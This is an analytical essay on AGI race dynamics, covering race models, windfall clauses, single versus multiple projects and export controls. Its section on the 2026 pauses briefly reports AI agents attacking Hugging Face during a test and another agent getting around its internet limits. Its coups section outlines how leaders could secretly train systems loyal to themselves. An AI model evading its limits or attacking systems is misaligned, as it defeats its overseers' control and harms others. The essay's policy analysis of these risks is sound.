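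The middle case also matters to the wider argument about whether racing is unavoidable. People who think racing is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate the dangers and overestimate the rewards, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If that is right, the main problem is mistrust, because each side would prefer to slow down if it could rely on the other to do the same.

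But firms may disagree about the danger. If one puts the yearly risk at 25% and the other at 10%, the sceptic sees no reason to hold back, and its progress may then persuade the cautious firm to race too. The model has only two firms, both of which know the risk, but a larger field is more likely to include a developer that underestimates it.

Competing firms can still develop a technology further than a single firm would. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a race in which a firm that stops can't start again. Even when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the more advanced one goes at least as far as a monopolist would, and sometimes further.

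Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a rival can't respond to what it hasn't seen. In the numerical example above, at a yearly risk of 18%, restraint can last only if each firm sees the other's progress within about six months. At 22%, it can last with a delay of up to about 20 months, and above 29%, with any delay. The six- and 20-month figures assume that firms value a profit due in a year at 61% of the same profit today. Firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside each firm and report on models before release.

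### What kind of openness makes a race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues warn against developers having more information, while Fudenberg and Koh want firms to reveal more. These positions conflict much less than they seem to if we distinguish between technical know-how, knowledge of rivals' progress, and proof of restraint.

| Information | Example | When it helps | When it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
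| Technical know-how | A training method | Everyone shares everything at once, so nobody can get ahead | It spreads late or in part, so rivals come closer but can still win |
| Rivals' progress | The test scores of an unreleased model | The gap is wide, or luck matters a lot | The gap is narrow and a small advantage decides the race |
| Proof of restraint | An evaluator's report that a company really has paused | Firms would slow down if others did | Each firm waits for the other to stop first |

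Gan found that sharing technical know-how could end the race. If every developer publishes all its discoveries about capability at once, they all work from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. Each developer's work also moves everyone forward, which makes it weigh the whole industry's risk against its own gain. In the model, developers then slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Sharing makes development safer here by weakening the incentive to innovate quickly, which was a drawback in the earlier discussion of know-how.

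Sharing is much less complete in practice. Gan notes that a developer that publishes late keeps a temporary head start, that private research restores the incentive to race, and that foreign rivals can read whatever domestic developers publish. Most of the leaks Hanson had in mind are also partial. A departing engineer or a distilled model helps a follower catch up but doesn't remove the prize for finishing first. That may be the worst combination for safety, because the leader has less time for precautions and still has a reason to hurry.

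Proof of restraint is different because it affects whether firms believe each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, if news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both firms may keep going until there is a disaster, even though each would have stopped if the other had. Very fast news prevents this, but moderately faster news can make things worse if each firm is unsure whether the other is willing to stop at all. Each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait. If the firms trust each other very little, even the fastest reporting doesn't help.

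An evaluator inside a company could report the company's exact progress or only whether it is keeping within an agreed limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that exact scores could make a close and decisive race worse, because each company would learn how little it needs to do to get ahead. Reporting only that both companies are within the limit would support restraint without giving them that information. But the companies would have to agree on the limit first, and an agreement to slow down could break competition law.

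### Can competitors be made to take care?

Rivals may compete on safety as well as speed. A bank won't buy a coding assistant that leaks its passwords, and a company whose model causes an embarrassing accident may lose customers to a more careful rival. Safety work can also improve the product by making a model follow instructions more reliably. The theoretical models above mostly leave out these benefits because they treat precautions only as a disadvantage to the developer.

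This reply is strong for harms that customers notice and can avoid by switching, but much weaker for a catastrophe, which also harms people who never bought the product. Suppose three equal developers would lose $300 billion between them in a disaster, and one of them adds a percentage point to the risk by hurrying. That adds $3 billion to their combined expected losses, but the developer responsible bears only $1 billion of it and none of the harm to the public. Customers can't easily compensate for this, because they can't judge from ordinary use whether a model might cause a disaster.

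A law can require every competitor to take a minimum level of precautions. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a one-month lead took 20% of full precautions. If both teams had to take at least 60%, the leader could use its one-month lead to take 70% without being overtaken. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%. A minimum therefore removes most of the danger of a close race, provided it covers every competitor and inspectors can check compliance.

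Requiring developers to devote more compute to safety may reduce risk less than limiting their research. In Gan's scenario, developers start with 5% of their compute on safety. Raising this to 25% for all of them reduces the chance of disaster only from 75% to 54%, partly because they respond by moving compute from serving customers to speeding up research. A common limit on research, with 5% of compute still on safety, reduces the chance of disaster to 6%. That limit is extreme because it leaves only 0.06% of compute for research on new capabilities and extends an 18-month development period to nearly six years. If no developer may finish more than a year late, the best common limit still leaves a 47% chance of disaster.

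One careful company can't easily replace a rule that all developers follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed. In Gan's scenario, they slow down only a little. When one of three developers adopts the very low research limit alone, the other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when all three follow the limit.

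Removing competition wouldn't guarantee safety either. In *Racing to Ruin*, a monopolist keeps developing as long as the next step raises its profit by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. If another month of development raises all future profits by 3% and adds a 2% chance of disaster, the monopolist continues. This is rational for the firm, but the rest of society would bear most of the loss. A single developer can also misjudge the danger, and it has no rival whose different approach might reveal the mistake.

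A lead makes AI development safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. OpenAI said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and the model then held first place for about a year. This fits the claim that a developer with a secure lead can be careful, but it is only one case, and OpenAI couldn't have known in advance how long its lead would last.

### What do the pauses of 2026 show?

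In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he said he thought so, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei's September call for a slowdown soon won support from Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

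Some companies did pause part of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

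These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the safety race, in which a developer with rivals a few weeks behind takes almost no precautions. They don't show that rivals restrain each other. OpenAI paused after failures of its own systems, which can expose it to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. A developer with no competitors might have paused for the same reasons, perhaps for longer. A two-week pause also uses up less than a third of a typical seven-week lead, so it isn't a strong test of whether a company would give up first place for safety.

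The calls to slow down are even harder to interpret. They fit the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms would rather slow down together than race. They also fit the explanation from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that companies may want common rules to relieve the pressure on all of them. But established companies that want protection from newcomers would say much the same thing, and critics have accused them of this motive. A public statement commits a company to little unless the company also accepts a limit that outsiders can check.

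The agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not include such a limit. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies may develop AI. Gan concludes that it may reduce risk by improving safety work but won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

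Better evidence would come from comparing the time developers spend on safety when their leads are long and when they are short. Evaluators inside the companies could record when each model finished training, how long the company tested it, and how close the nearest rival was at the time. Testing that regularly got shorter as rivals drew closer would support the objection to Hanson's proposal. If a company slowed down after seeing proof that its rival had, and stayed slow when it could have taken the lead, that would be good evidence that close competitors can restrain each other.

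## Would sharing the gains, or running one supervised project, work better?

Neither sharing the gains from AI nor running one supervised project would prevent dominance by itself. Sharing the gains can make a race calmer by leaving the losers better off, but it can't restrain a winner powerful enough to break its promises. One supervised project would end the race between the developers it absorbed, but it would also have far more power than any of them had alone. It would depend on rules and people inside it to keep its leaders in check.

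### How do cross-holdings change a race?

Take two firms with equal chances of winning a prize of 100. Without cross-holdings, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If each firm owns 30% of the other, the loser gets 30 and the winner keeps 70, so the difference between winning and losing falls from 100 to 40. (Some of the loser's 30 then flows back to the winner, which owns part of the loser. The firms' outside shareholders end up with about 77 and 23.)

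The smaller difference between winning and losing can make a firm less willing to risk a disaster. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one firm can skip a safety test. Skipping it adds a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both firms with nothing, but raises the firm's chance of winning from 50% to 60% if no disaster occurs. Without cross-holdings, skipping the test raises the firm's expected payoff from 50 to 54. With a 70–30 split, skipping it lowers the expected payoff from 50 to 48.6, so the firm runs the test.

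Hanson illustrated his sharing deals with Imperial, a board game in which players are bankers who lend to the great powers before the First World War. Whoever has lent a country the most controls it, so a player whose country faces an attack can buy control of the attacker instead of fighting it.

Real investments often bring profits without that kind of control. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024 and had a right to part of its profits, but it had no seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled it, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Even a board seat gives shareholders little protection if the company can ignore the law, because they rely on courts to make it pay them. A dominant developer might be able to defy those courts. Cross-holdings are therefore a reasonable protection against losing a commercial race, but they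 offer only weak protection if the winner seizes political power.

Some investors already own parts of several developers. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia, both of which have backed OpenAI, announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic. If one of these developers falls behind, they lose less than an investor who put everything into that company. But investors rarely decide how long a developer tests a model. Executives and researchers make that decision, and they usually hold most of their shares in their own company.

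The stakes also tend to be one-way. Google owns 14% of Anthropic, so it would get 14 if Anthropic won a prize of 100, but Anthropic owns no part of Google and would get nothing if Google won.

### A promise to give away the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI developers would promise to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. The original aim was to spread the benefits fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the clause could also make the race safer.

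They add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms take fewer precautions the more they mind a rival winning (their "enmity", *e*). Losing is less bad if the winner has to give money to causes that the loser also values. If firms pledge a share *τ* of the prize, enmity falls from *e* to *e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *d* is how bad they consider the donations, from 0 (as good as winning the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

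In the earlier example, a leader three months ahead took 60% of full precautions. If firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28 and the same leader takes full precautions. A leader one month ahead raises its precautions from 20% to 36% of the full level, and would take full precautions only if firms pledged at least 83% of the prize.

Which causes receive the money also matters. If firms dislike the causes enough that *d* is 0.8, a leader three months ahead takes only 72% of full precautions.

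Firms might worry that signing would put them at a disadvantage, so Bova and colleagues have the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. They find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. For two firms with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range from 0 to 2 and are visible to both, their formulas imply that the same pledge of half the prize, with *d* at 0.2, lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 25%. It also raises each firm's expected payoff from 0.29 to 0.49 of the prize, counting the value the firm places on the donations.

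Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to back out of a promise to share the gains when they learn who is ahead. But firms make that choice before anyone has won, and the temptation to break the promise is much greater afterwards. Bova and colleagues accept that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their model also assumes that the prize can be divided, as profits can, but a developer's power over a government would be hard to divide.

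### What happened to OpenAI's promises?

OpenAI once made a version of each commitment. It limited what its investors could earn and promised to step aside for a safer rival.

When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped Microsoft's share of future profits at 100 times its initial $1 billion investment. Profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The cap resembled a windfall clause because it took effect only if the company became enormously profitable.

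The cap did not last long enough to be tested. Mint reports that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional company without caps. OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, and its nonprofit foundation received about a quarter of the new company's shares.

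A quarter of the shares is worth more to the nonprofit than the profits above a cap if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much less in the extreme case that people worried about dominance have in mind. Suppose the caps had allowed investors $500 billion in total. If the company distributed $400 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the caps but $100 billion from its shares. If it distributed $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4.5 trillion under the caps but only $1.25 trillion from its shares.

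In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five new principles that leave out this promise. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* reports a much looser commitment: OpenAI may at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before it goes further. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) described the five principles as guiding its work, so nobody should now count on it to step aside.

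OpenAI's original promise to help a rival had weaknesses. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether the rival was safe and close enough to success. When the top developers are only weeks apart, each can also believe that the others should help it.

Stepping aside would also make success more uneven across developers. The promise would have made the end of the race calmer by making it more one-sided. With five equally strong developers and normally distributed results, the best is on average 0.67 standard deviations ahead of the second. If the second drops out, the leader is on average 1.16 standard deviations ahead of its nearest remaining rival, even before it gets any help.

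### Can a leader buy restraint with its discoveries?

A leader could share some of its know-how on condition that the follower gives up the most dangerous research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models such a pact between two states.

Each state builds up its knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. A discovery brings some immediate benefit and may be the breakthrough to "transformative AI" that ends the race. From then on, the winner benefits in every period and the loser suffers a loss. Research also costs money and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

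Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If either state breaks the terms, sharing ends and they go back to competing.

In the main numerical example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning has a value of 1 per period, and losing has a value of -4. The pact holds only when the gap is one particular size.

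| Gap | Leader's choice | Laggard's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Share | Race, because it has a good chance of overtaking | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Share | Stop research | The pact holds |
| 3 or more discoveries | Stop sharing, because the laggard is little threat | Stop research if the leader shares | Race |

When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing from 4 to 1 in their model, the leader had less to fear from a race and refused to share, however large or small its lead. If research brings only small immediate benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without a pact, but if those benefits are very large, the pact doesn't work whatever the size of the lead.

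Other policies could break the pact by changing the gap between developers. In the main example, the pact holds with a gap of two discoveries, but it would break if a leak cut the gap to one or export controls widened it to three. The model measures the gap in discoveries instead of months, so it can't show whether the present gap between American and Chinese developers is the right size for a pact.

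A leader could also pay the laggard to stop its research, but payments sometimes fail where sharing discoveries works. While the laggard does no research, it falls further behind, until the leader no longer fears it and can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader still has a reason to honour the pact. Stafford and Trager find that in other cases only payments work.

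They also find that the pact can survive when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may still prefer to comply if the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents are very damaging.

Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, but many insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Security guarantees from allies explain part of this. The effect of civilian help is disputed. Some studies find that countries receiving this help are more likely to pursue weapons, but one of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes countries less likely to start a weapons programme.

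Separating safe from dangerous research would probably be harder in AI than in nuclear technology. A developer can use the same chips and many of the same methods for a medical model and a forbidden one, whereas converting a nuclear power station to make bombs would take time.

The pact is also much better at preventing accidents than dominance. The laggard gets useful technology and both states suffer fewer accidents, but the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. Stafford and Trager do not include limits on what the leader may do with it. To guard against dominance, the agreement would need those limits and a way to enforce them after the race ends.

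### A paid matchmaker between laboratories

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes an organisation that would help AI laboratories cooperate and charge them for it. The charge is a Pigouvian tax, which makes people pay for the harm they do to others. Here, cooperation does harm by speeding up AI and leaving less time for safety work.

The proposal starts from a race model in which launching first can be better than launching second, even though both firms expect to lose. Suppose the prize is $50 billion, launching costs $10 billion, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each firm $200 billion. If there is no disaster, the first firm to launch gets four fifths of the prize and the follower gets the rest. The first firm then expects to lose $18 billion and the follower $32 billion, so each rushes to be first, though both would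 be better off if nobody launched. Firms would rush for any prize above about $21 billion, but the first to launch expects a profit only if the prize is above about $78 billion.

The matchmaker would arrange for laboratories to pool compute, exchange data and share designs that don't give away their competitive secrets. It would spend its fees on safety research. As AI became safer, the range of prizes that cause a reckless race would shrink and eventually disappear. In the example, the range disappears when the chance of disaster falls from 20% to about 1.7%.

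Kapelko's argument depends on several assumptions:

- Laboratories would gain a lot from cooperating, but arranging and policing deals by themselves costs more than they would gain.
- The matchmaker can exclude laboratories that go around it, and there are so few that it would notice.
- It can estimate how much each deal speeds up development and how costly a disaster would be.
- The safety research it pays for does little to make AI more capable.

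Kapelko treats it as crucial that safety research does little to improve AI's capabilities. If it improves them too much, no number of deals makes the mechanism work. In a stricter version of the model, even a small improvement in capabilities from this research makes a very large programme counterproductive. Safety also improves slowly. When initial progress is slow, doubling the number of deals shortens the wait by only about 30%.

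The correct fee may also be too high for laboratories to accept. The fee and the gain from a deal both rise with how much the deal achieves, so whether laboratories join depends largely on how the cost of a disaster compares with their value. Suppose two years of safety work give an 80% chance of a safe launch, and laboratories' values grow by 30% a year. Kapelko's formulas imply that two laboratories worth $1 trillion each would join only if a disaster would cost less than about $1.9 trillion. A global catastrophe could easily cost more. A lower fee would attract the laboratories, but it would no longer cover the extra danger from their cooperation.

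The matchmaker is therefore least likely to attract members when the danger is greatest. Deals between leading laboratories could also put them further ahead of everyone else. Kapelko doesn't expect the matchmaker to connect American and Chinese government programmes, which barely cooperate now.

### Would one Western project be safer than several?

All these arrangements keep the competitors separate. A government could instead merge them, or close all but one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its writers describe as rough, compares a single project with several.

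| Issue | How one project could help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | It has no Western rivals | Regulation could also slow several projects, and rivals may compete to be safer |
| Racing with China | Pooled compute could lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause | China might merge its own projects, while bureaucracy might slow the American one |
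| Security | It has fewer systems to protect and more help from the government | It attracts earlier and more serious attacks, and a huge project has more staff and buildings to protect |
| Concentration of power | The government could design limits on the project from the start | Nobody else has the skill and the motive to expose abuse, and the project is closer to the government |

Forethought considers it very unclear whether one project would be better. It tentatively guesses that merging projects would do more harm than good, because the clearest effect would be to concentrate power and the benefits are doubtful.

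A company with rivals has to sell good products to stay in business, so other people get access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. The government might require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but Forethought points out that such rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and easier to reverse.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, also argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and proposes shared safety standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this view because it would lose its independence in a merger, but that doesn't make the view wrong.

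Some readers of Forethought's note argued that it underrated security, because several projects are only as secure as the weakest one and more people would know secrets they could leak. If each project has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 10% with one project and 41% with five. Each of the five would have to cut its risk to about 2% to bring the overall chance down to 10%.

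Forethought would reply that thieves try harder when there is only one target. But in this example, they would have to make the equivalent of five times as many attempts before the single project was as risky as the five together. The critics therefore seem right that one project would probably be harder to steal from, unless the government also imposed very strict security on all five.

Another objection is that the comparison should be at the same level of capability, not on the same date. If pooling compute brings a dangerous ability forward by a year, the single project has a year less to prepare its defences. This could reduce its advantage in security and safety research.

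Someone who mainly fears an AI that nobody can control may still prefer one project, because fewer developers could then build such an AI by mistake. There is more reason to want several projects if the main fear is that the people in charge of a single one would misuse their power.

### The case for an allied partnership

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. It would start with a pilot, grow gradually and eventually absorb the remaining Western projects. Belfield ranks it against the alternatives on seven properties.

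| Property | Private companies | One national project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to intensify a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are Belfield's judgements, not measurements. The allied partnership ranks first on five properties but last on feasibility, which is a serious drawback because a project that never starts provides none of the other benefits.

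The main attraction is that several governments would make decisions together. Allies also supply things the United States needs, including chips from Taiwan's factories and essential chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML. They could threaten to withhold these if the United States ignored them, though many depend on it for their defence.

Belfield compares the partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads. Allies get technology and contracts partly according to how much they contribute. The programme shows that allies can share a sensitive military project, but it is notorious for delays and rising costs. An AI project with similar delays could lose its lead.

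Belfield also expected training to become too expensive for almost any company. That argument looks weaker given how much the largest technology companies are investing. The case for a partnership now depends more on whether governments would use the technology more responsibly than companies would.

An allied project could still dominate people outside it. Belfield thinks a joint project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, and leaves agreements with adversaries to the final stage. Until then, China would face one combined rival and might well speed up its own AI development.

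### Which checks would prevent a coup?

A project can pass every test for accidents and theft and still help its leaders seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have usually needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials who could refuse. If AI systems can do the work of all these people, a very small group might not need anyone else's help.

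They describe three routes to such a coup. Having several projects helps against some of them much more than others.

| Route to power | Checks inside the project or government | Would rival projects help? |
|---|---|---|
| A political or military leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that leader | Systems that refuse illegal orders from anyone, and oversight by legislatures and courts | Only if the government buys from several suppliers, since a leader could otherwise choose the most obedient one |
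| A project's leaders secretly train their systems to be loyal to them | Outside audits of models and training data, with several people needed to approve changes | Partly, because rivals' experts might discover it, but each project is also another place where it could happen |
| A few insiders have sole use of the best abilities in hacking, weapons design or strategy | Records of internal use that insiders can't alter, and equal access for overseers | Yes, if rivals are close behind, but very little if one project has a large secret lead |

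More projects mean more potential plotters as well as more people who could stop a plot. Suppose each project has a 2% chance of containing a serious plot. The chance of at least one plot is then 2% with one project and nearly 10% with five. If a plot would succeed half the time when there is only one project, the chance of a coup in that case is 1%. Five projects are safer only if rivals cut each plot's chance of success from a half to less than about a tenth.

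Rivals that are only weeks or months behind could plausibly detect a plot and help defend against it, because their systems would be of similar quality. This is much less plausible if the plotters have a secret internal model that is far better than anyone else's. Rivals also offer little protection against a government that can give orders to all of them. Having several projects is therefore a useful safeguard, but it doesn't replace internal checks.

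Belfield describes a lock built into chips that would prevent a large training run from starting until every partner had approved it. This would give each partner a veto, and it could be hard to evade. But it would not stop someone from misusing a model the partners had already trained. To prevent that, the lock would also have to control who can run the model, and for what purposes.

Developers have started to give outside organisations access to assess their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that began in November 2026 with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They evaluate whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. The rules cover secure on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, and how to settle disputes and publish results.

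Assessors with this sort of access could also look for secret loyalties and check who uses the strongest internal models. But OpenAI's pilot is voluntary and is about the safety of its models. To guard against a coup, assessors would need to report to someone the company's leaders can't dismiss. If the project belonged to the government, the assessors would need to report to a legislature or court as well as to the officials in charge.

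Forethought favours measures that help whether there is one project or several, and these checks would help in either case. A government could require them of every frontier developer now, while none is strong enough to refuse, and keep them if it later merged the developers.

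## Would governments that want to lead adopt such policies?

Governments that want to lead in AI may accept measures that keep their own developers closely matched, but they have strong reasons to reject any that also help a foreign rival. The United States and China each share some know-how and withhold some, and neither has agreed to limit how far ahead it may get.

Suppose the leading American developer is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and six months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. If the leader publishes enough for every follower to halve the gap, its lead over its American rival shrinks by two weeks, while the country's lead over China shrinks by three months. American officials who value the national lead would consider this a bad trade.

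Some of Hanson's measures help foreign developers much less than others do. A court can block a merger, or a government can lend compute to domestic start-ups, without giving anything to developers abroad, whereas published methods and open weights are available to everyone. A government that wants competition at home and a wide lead over other countries should therefore prefer competition law and public compute to openness. But a wide national lead would leave foreign developers too far behind to act as a check on the leading company.

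### How do current policies affect the leads?

| Policy | Success variance within a country | Success variance between countries |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Little direct effect in the US. Raises it in China if the largest firms get most of the scarce chips | Raises |
| US licences to sell older chips to China | Raises it in China if only a few firms get them | Lowers |
| US support for open-weight models | Lowers | Lowers, if the models are better than what foreign developers already have |
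| Protecting developers' secrets | Raises it if the rules also stop domestic rivals from learning | Raises |
| Chinese open-weight releases | Lowers | Lowers, mostly by helping countries without a leading developer |
| China's proposed export ban on AI tools for attacking infrastructure | Little effect | Raises it between China and countries that rely on its models |

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell chips designed to fall just under the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. The Biden administration extended the licence requirement worldwide in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the extension. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an advanced chip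 but not Nvidia's best.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows how large this loosening could have been. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and officials approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. But a Commerce Department official said in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China, so the approvals have narrowed the gap much less than they would have if all the approved chips had shipped.

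Renting chips abroad has probably mattered more. Chinese companies could use restricted chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere without importing them. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, cites an estimate that about 23% of China's AI computing power comes from abroad.

A US rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 chips would take more than seven months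 to repeat the final training of Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to repeat that of GPT-5. The limit therefore allows enough computing power for small projects but not for training near the frontier.

It is uncertain how much this widens the American lead. The German article gives an estimate that China will have the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2026 and had been on course to add 1.3 million in 2027, about half of them rented abroad. If the rule stopped all new renting but left existing contracts alone, China would end 2027 with about 2.35 million instead of 3 million. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would set Chinese developers back by five or six weeks. The article also relays a report that several Chinese laboratories are stretching the time between releases from six months to a year or more. That would be a much longer delay, but the evidence is second-hand.

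The controls also have weaknesses. Reuters reports that in March, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The rule on renting may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency behind the rule had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations.

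Jensen Huang of Nvidia and his allies argue that export controls hand the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Huawei now says its next AI chip will be ready three quarters ahead of schedule. If the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they could widen the American lead for a few years and narrow it later.

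### Open models and secrets

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, encouraged American developers to release open-weight models, partly because other countries might otherwise build on Chinese ones. It also called for tighter enforcement of chip controls. These aims conflict little when an American open model is no better than Chinese models, because it can attract users abroad while Chinese developers learn little from it. The conflict becomes serious when a developer releases a frontier model, which is also when a release would do most to prevent one developer from dominating.

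Protecting secrets raises a similar problem. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and computing systems to benefit China. Prosecuting espionage mainly protects the national lead, but other ways of keeping secrets from China also keep them from domestic rivals. A developer that bans distillation, for example, shuts out American start-ups as well as DeepSeek. A government could strictly protect the weights of the best models while leaving staff free to move between domestic employers. That would let much know-how keep spreading at home, though a few of the staff who move might take secrets abroad.

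Chinese policy has favoured openness. In August 2025 the State Council published a plan for spreading AI through the economy that included support for open-source development. Openness suits a country that is behind and short of chips, because users elsewhere can run its models on their own computers and improve them. It also gives smaller Chinese firms a strong model to build on. American developers can use the published methods too, so openness helps everyone behind the frontier more than it closes the gap between the leading developers.

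China's incentives would change if it took the lead. Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the hacking skills of the models they release, and Alibaba has kept its latest flagship closed, which suggests that Chinese developers already see limits to openness. Their reasons may have more to do with misuse and profit than with national advantage, but the effect on countries that rely on downloads is the same.

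### Have governments agreed to anything that limits dominance?

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September doesn't limit dominance. A company could keep all its promises about internal controls and outside audits and still be two years ahead of everyone else, or reserve its best system for its own use. The outside auditor might help if its job included checking who uses the company's strongest internal models.

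The United States and China have concentrated on accidents and military use. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up an AI safety channel and announced a dialogue on AI (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese account was broader and less specific, and quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control.

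The military promise to keep humans involved is somewhat relevant to dominance, because a coup is harder if soldiers can refuse to take part. But one officer approving the decisions of a thousand machines would satisfy that promise. To protect against a coup, the promise would need to specify how many people must approve an action and whether they can refuse.

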